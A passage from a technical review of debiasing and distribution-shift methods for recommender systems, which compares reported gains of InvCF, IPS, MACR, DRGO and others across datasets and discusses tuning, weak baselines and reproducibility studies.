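6. List every method that uses random data, whether for training or for choosing settings, and give the baseline the same data for tuning.
7. Choose all settings on validation data that come from a different period or source than the test data, and open the test set once.
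8. Rank the whole candidate catalogue, and print K/N, the recall of a random order, beside the results.
9. Run at least five seeds, report the mean and the spread, and resample the test users to get a range for each difference.
10. Report accuracy on shifted and unshifted data, and on old and new items, in separate columns.
11. Publish the split files and the chosen settings with the code.
12. If the gain survives, confirm it in a live test on a small share of users before replacing the old model.

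## When the reported gains appear and how large they are

The size of a reported gain depends on the kind of shift, the backbone and who ran the test. In the widest comparison, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced InvCF and tested it against six other methods. On a test set with clicks spread almost evenly over the videos in the Tencent data, matrix factorisation had an NDCG@20 of 0.0081. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) raised this to 0.0147, streaming DRO to 0.0144, MACR to only 0.0089 and InvCF to 0.0165. On validation data as skewed as the training data, IPS lowered NDCG@20 from 0.0542 to 0.0329, while streaming DRO raised it to 0.0810 and InvCF to 0.0748.

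The table gives each method's change in NDCG@20 over its backbone, with matrix factorisation first and LightGCN second in each cell. Two methods are new here. Sam+reg balances the training examples and penalises any link between scores and popularity, and CD²AN trains a biased and an unbiased model together.

| Method | No shift (Tencent validation) | Near-even clicks (Tencent) | Random exposure (Yahoo!R3) | Later period (Douban Movie) | Weekdays to weekends (Meituan) |
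|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone's score | 0.0542 / 0.0684 | 0.0081 / 0.0114 | 0.0476 / 0.0686 | 0.0552 / 0.0558 | 0.2250 / 0.2574 |
| IPS | −39% / −20% | +81% / +27% | +2% / −11% | −27% / −6% | −9% / −5% |
| MACR | −10% / −3% | +10% / −11% | +13% / +1% | +6% / +7% | −5% / −2% |
| CausE | −3% / −4% | +12% / +2% | +20% / +1% | +5% / +6% | +7% / +2% |
| Sam+reg | 0% / 0% | +1% / +24% | +15% / +1% | +5% / +3% | +1% / +3% |
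| Streaming DRO | +49% / +27% | +78% / −4% | +39% / −4% | 0% / +11% | +33% / −11% |
| CD²AN | +19% / +31% | +47% / +18% | +45% / −7% | 0% / +8% | +18% / +2% |
| InvCF | +38% / +33% | +104% / +31% | +54% / +5% | +9% / +14% | +37% / +8% |

### Gains that follow the shift and gains that do not

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gains most where clicks are spread evenly, as its weights assume, and loses on skewed data. On the three shifted Tencent test sets, its gain with matrix factorisation rose from 63% to 78% to 81% as the KL divergence from the training data rose from 0.36 to 0.74 to 1.13. On Douban Movie, IPS lost 27% because it gave extra weight to every little-watched film, when later viewing was just as concentrated but partly on different films.

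InvCF's gains follow the shift much less closely. With LightGCN, it gained 33% on the skewed validation data and 38%, 35% and 31% on the three shifted tests. A method that corrects a shift should help more as the shift grows and little when there is none, so similar gains everywhere suggest that the model is simply better trained. With matrix factorisation, the gain jumps from 38% on validation data to 105% on the mildest shifted test, but it stays at about that level as the shift grows.

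The Meituan results suggest the same. Item popularity there hardly differs between weekdays and weekends, yet InvCF gained 37% with matrix factorisation and streaming DRO gained 33%.

Different losses could explain these results. Zhang and colleagues tuned a softmax temperature for InvCF, streaming DRO and CD²AN, but not for the backbones, MACR or CausE. Some methods may therefore differ from their backbone in using a stronger loss as well as a correction. In the InvCF ablation on Yahoo!R3, matrix factorisation with the softmax loss alone scored 0.0688. IPS (0.0487), MACR (0.0539), CausE (0.0573) and streaming DRO (0.0661) scored lower, CD²AN (0.0690) scored about the same, and InvCF (0.0732) scored 6% higher.

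MACR's penalty constant c worked best at 29 with LightGCN on the Adressa news data, but Zhang and colleagues apparently tried only values from 0.1 down to 0.00000001, which subtract almost nothing. They also chose settings on skewed validation data, where a strong penalty scores poorly. They did this deliberately, to test how methods perform when nobody knows the test distribution in advance. MACR's row therefore shows how it performs without that knowledge, and is little evidence of how it would perform with it.

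A large percentage gain can be small in absolute terms. On the near-even Tencent test, InvCF doubled NDCG@20 for matrix factorisation, and the share of users with at least one hit in their top 20 rose from 3.5% to 7.3%. On Douban Movie, that share rose from 35.1% to 37.6%.

### Why the backbone sets the size of the gain

In four of the table's five columns, InvCF gained less with LightGCN than with matrix factorisation. The size of the gain depends mostly on how low the backbone scored without InvCF. On Yahoo!R3, matrix factorisation alone scores 31% below LightGCN, but with InvCF they score 0.0732 and 0.0718 respectively.

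Coat is the extreme case. Matrix factorisation had a Recall@20 of 0.0741 on this dataset, close to the roughly 0.068 expected from ranking its 295 coats at random. Adding InvCF to matrix factorisation raised recall to 0.2672, a gain of 261%. However, LightGCN reached 0.2658 without InvCF, and adding InvCF improved its recall by only about 1%.

The same thing happened with DRGO, the robust graph method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025. They added it to LightGCN and to two contrastive models, SimGCL and LightGCL. Contrastive models train each vector to stay closer to an altered copy of itself than to other vectors, and SimGCL makes its copies by adding noise. Recall@20 was:

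| Backbone | Food (temporal), alone | Food, with DRGO | Yelp2018 (popularity), alone | Yelp2018, with DRGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.0404 | 0.0497 | 0.0035 | 0.0168 |
| SimGCL | 0.0414 | 0.0500 | 0.0106 | 0.0172 |
| LightGCL | 0.0181 | 0.0442 | 0.0054 | 0.0142 |

On Yelp2018, DRGO's gain is 380% over LightGCN but 62% over SimGCL, mostly because the starting scores of those two models differ threefold. The final scores differ by about a fifth.

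The same backbone's baseline score can differ between papers. When Zhao and colleagues introduced CNSDiff later in 2025, their baseline with random negatives, apparently the same LightGCN model, scored 0.0079 on Yelp2018 instead of 0.0035. The tests seem to be the same, since the scores for InvCF and AdvInfoNCE match to the last digit, as do the baseline's scores on KuaiRec. Against 0.0079, DRGO's gain falls to 113%. DR-GNN scored 0.0076, more than double the 0.0035 baseline but slightly below the 0.0079 one.

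Changing the backbone can also matter more than adding a correction. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 GenCAR experiments, the generative backbone reached an NDCG@20 of 0.1842 on MovieLens-100K, 86% above matrix factorisation. Adding GenCAR lowered NDCG@20 to 0.1798, although Recall@10 rose.

### The same methods in rivals' hands

Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, so inventors' results probably overstate how well a method works and rival groups' results probably understate it. The next table collects results for competing methods from the three papers that introduced DRGO, GenCAR and InvGCLLM. *Large Language Model Enhanced Graph Invariant Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* describes InvGCLLM, which uses a language model to edit the graph of clicks.

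The scores are Recall@20 in the DRGO and GenCAR tests and Recall@10 in the InvGCLLM tests. The plain model is matrix factorisation in the GenCAR tests and LightGCN in the others. The contrastive model is SimGCL in the DRGO tests and SGL, which trains on altered copies of the graph, in the InvGCLLM tests. A dash means the researchers did not run the method.

| Shift | Data | Tested alongside | Plain model | IPS | CausE | MACR | InvCF | Contrastive model |
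|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Yelp2018 | DRGO | 0.0035 | – | – | – | 0.0013 | 0.0106 |
| Popularity | Amazon-Book | GenCAR | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | – |
| Popularity | Amazon-Book | InvGCLLM | 0.0291 | – | – | – | 0.0289 | 0.0312 |
| Popularity | Douban | InvGCLLM | 0.0745 | – | – | – | 0.0734 | 0.0744 |
| Exposure | KuaiRec | DRGO | 0.1120 | – | – | – | 0.1034 | 0.1196 |
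| Exposure | Coat | GenCAR | 0.1238 | 0.1175 | 0.0956 | 0.0317 | 0.1183 | – |
| Exposure | Yahoo!R3 | InvGCLLM | 0.1529 | – | – | – | 0.1563 | 0.1571 |
| Temporal | Food | DRGO | 0.0404 | – | – | – | 0.0033 | 0.0414 |
| Temporal | MovieLens-100K | GenCAR | 0.0794 | 0.0636 | 0.0623 | 0.0027 | 0.0638 | – |
| Temporal | MovieLens-1M | InvGCLLM | 0.1349 | – | – | – | 0.1373 | 0.1425 |

InvCF beat the plain model in two of the ten rows, by about 2% each time. IPS, CausE and MACR lost to matrix factorisation wherever Wang and colleagues ran them. The contrastive models have no component designed for distribution shift, yet they beat InvCF in all seven rows that include both. They also beat LightGCN in six of those rows and tied with it in the seventh. Their gains over LightGCN were 2% to 7%, except for the threefold gain on Yelp2018. None of the three papers includes a plain softmax model, which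 matters because a carefully tuned softmax loss matched AdvInfoNCE and BSL in the tests that introduced PSL in 2024.

Several of these scores reflect the set-up more than the methods. The GenCAR version of Amazon-Book has 89,911 items, so ranking them at random would give a Recall@20 of about 0.0002. The row therefore compares models that learned almost nothing. GenCAR's backbone, which started from item vectors computed from text, did much better on the same data, with a Recall@20 of 0.0086. The text helped far more here than any correction to the clicks.

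A random order would score about 0.067 on Coat and 0.014 on MovieLens-100K, and MACR scores well below both. Its score on Yahoo!R3 in the 2025 tests of PPD was also well below random. Setting c too high would explain such scores. If that is the cause, researchers comparing their own methods with MACR have set c far too low in some tests and far too high in others.

InvCF's score on Food, less than a tenth of LightGCN's, also looks like an error. One possible cause is that the paper and the released code number the loss weights differently. The evaluation may also be at fault. In the DRGO tests, InvCF's Recall@10 on Yelp2018 (0.0016) is higher than its Recall@20 (0.0013), which is impossible. The same anomaly appears in DRGO's own results on unshifted Food data and in the results on unshifted KuaiRec data for AdvInfoNCE, which shares a first author with InvCF.

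The ranking of methods also changed between two papers from the same group. In the DRGO paper, AdvInfoNCE and DR-GNN beat LightGCN on KuaiRec, with Recall@20 of 0.1254 and 0.1266 against 0.1120. In the CNSDiff paper, LightGCN again scored 0.1120, but AdvInfoNCE scored only 0.0985 and DR-GNN only 0.1066.

In the InvGCLLM tests, DR-GNN beat LightGCN on NDCG@10 on all four datasets, by 44% on Amazon-Book, 17% on Douban, 15% on MovieLens-1M and 5% on Yahoo!R3. InvCF's gains were smaller and less consistent, ranging from −0.3% to 5%.

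Under temporal shift, forecasting popularity has performed best in other groups' tests. In Tan and colleagues' 2025 tests on later data, PDA beat LightGCN's Recall@20 on all three datasets, by 13% to 80%. The methods in the table above that remove popularity did not do comparably well on later data. This makes sense because PDA adds information about the test period instead of removing information about the training period.

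### What independent teams found

Some researchers rerun published models without proposing their own, so they have no motive to make a baseline look weak. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined 13 papers from leading outlets on recommenders that try to infer why a user is browsing. Only five came with code that the team could run. Each of those five models consistently performed worse than at least one older, simpler model once the team had tuned the older models with 35 to 50 trials.

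One of the five, DGCF, is relevant to InvCF because it also uses distance correlation to keep parts of its vectors independent. Its Recall@20 on the original random splits was:

| Result | Gowalla | Yelp2018 | Amazon-Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGCF, as first published | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.039 |
| DGCF, published code and settings | 0.133 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| DGCF, after another team tuned it | 0.173 | 0.062 | 0.038 |
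| RP³β | 0.183 | 0.067 | 0.068 |

Tuning alone raised DGCF's score by 30% on Gowalla and more than tripled it on Amazon-Book. These improvements are as large as many of the gains in debiasing papers, and they show how badly a method can do when rival researchers run it with the wrong settings. RP³β, the simple method that won, uses walks along the links between users and items and has one parameter that adjusts for item popularity. It beat the version without that parameter on all three datasets, so it would give debiasing papers a baseline that takes little compute and is hard to beat.

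Shehzad and colleagues also found a serious data leak in KGIN, another of the five. In the Last-FM split that its authors supplied, the training set included interactions from the test set, which affected 17,290 of 23,566 users.

Ferrari Dacrema, Benigni and Ferro (2024), in *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers*, reran graph recommenders, including LightGCN, and reproduced slightly less than half of the reported results, even though they counted a result as reproduced if at least one metric on a dataset came within 2% of the published value. In some cases the original code used test data to decide when to stop training. Most of the methods failed to beat simple baselines, and on Amazon-Book they fell far behind. A correction that improves LightGCN on Amazon-Book may still leave it below a model that recommends items similar to those a user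 has already chosen.

Diffusion models have a similar record. Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, tested four of them from the 2023 and 2024 meetings of SIGIR, a leading information retrieval conference, and found that at least one existing baseline matched or beat each model. The accuracy of some models varied by as much as 18% between runs, which is more than CNSDiff's lead of 4% to 8% over the best competitor on Food. Benigni and colleagues also argue that diffusion models suit this task poorly, because they can generate many plausible histories for one user while offline tests reward a single, nearly fixed list.

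Benigni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a well-implemented and well-tuned BPR model matched several of that year's best models. Part of the softmax loss's large lead over BPR in debiasing papers may therefore come from poorly tuned BPR. But they also cite a comparison in which some complex graph models beat the traditional ones on some datasets.

None of these three studies was designed to test debiasing methods, so their evidence about them is indirect. Two other studies provide more direct evidence. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' re-evaluation on Yahoo!R3, both propensity methods performed worse than matrix factorisation, and in Bai and colleagues' tests, InvPref's gains in NDCG@5 were all below 10%. InvCF's lead over the best other method in its own paper was similar, between 2% and 13% in NDCG@20.

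### Invariant learning against tuned ordinary training

Invariant learning has the same difficulty outside recommendation. Chen and colleagues, who work on improving IRM, write that most objectives designed for shifted data still struggle or even do worse than ordinary training (ERM), citing results from the DomainBed and WILDS benchmarks.

ERM is hard to beat because the unstable signal often helps prediction in every training environment, as in the examples with two signals. This is often the case in recommendation logs, where popular items get more clicks every month, even if the strength of the link between popularity and clicks varies. Tuning on validation data from those months then leads to a weak invariance penalty, or none.

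The choice of which trained model to keep also affects accuracy. Chen and colleagues proposed a selection rule that uses both the ordinary loss and the invariance penalty. On three DomainBed datasets, it improved the accuracy of the selected models by up to 10% with the same training methods. Better selection can therefore improve accuracy as much as many published methods reportedly do.

These results do not rule out a benefit. Chen and colleagues brought IRM to high accuracy on six WILDS datasets with an improved optimiser that adjusts the penalty weights during training. But daily retraining beat IRM and V-REx in Zhu, Fu and colleagues' tests on shopping data, so an operator who can retrain every day already has a strong alternative to invariant learning.

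### Benchmark shifts, real shifts and live tests

ERM is hard to beat even on WILDS, which consists of real shifts, such as images from new hospitals. Supporters of invariance methods can argue that a tie with ERM on a benchmark is weak evidence about a recommender in use, because real shifts differ from benchmark shifts. They are partly right, since the coloured digits in DomainBed, for example, involve an artificial reversal that no shop or streaming service is likely to see, but this objection is weaker for WILDS.

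The same reply also counts against the largest gains for debiasing. With matrix factorisation, InvCF doubled accuracy on the near-even Tencent test, which has a KL divergence of 1.13 from its training data. It improved accuracy by 9% on the Douban Movie time split, where the divergence is 0.16. A service whose future data resembles the Douban split should expect a gain much closer to 9%.

Live tests would give stronger evidence because they measure what people do with a new list, not how well a model predicts their reactions to an old one. InvCF, DRGO, CNSDiff and GenCAR were tested only offline. The clearest live result comes from Zhu, Fu and colleagues, who measured a 2.33% rise in sales value per user when they added altered training examples to daily retraining. The same change had raised the offline AUC for clicks by only 0.004.

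A small offline gain can therefore be worth having, though one example is not enough to show how offline gains convert into sales. The test also supports part of the proponents' reply, because the combined system held up better than daily retraining alone during a major promotion. Averaging over ordinary days would have hidden most of that difference, so offline tests for this kind of benefit should score days with promotions, holidays or large releases separately.
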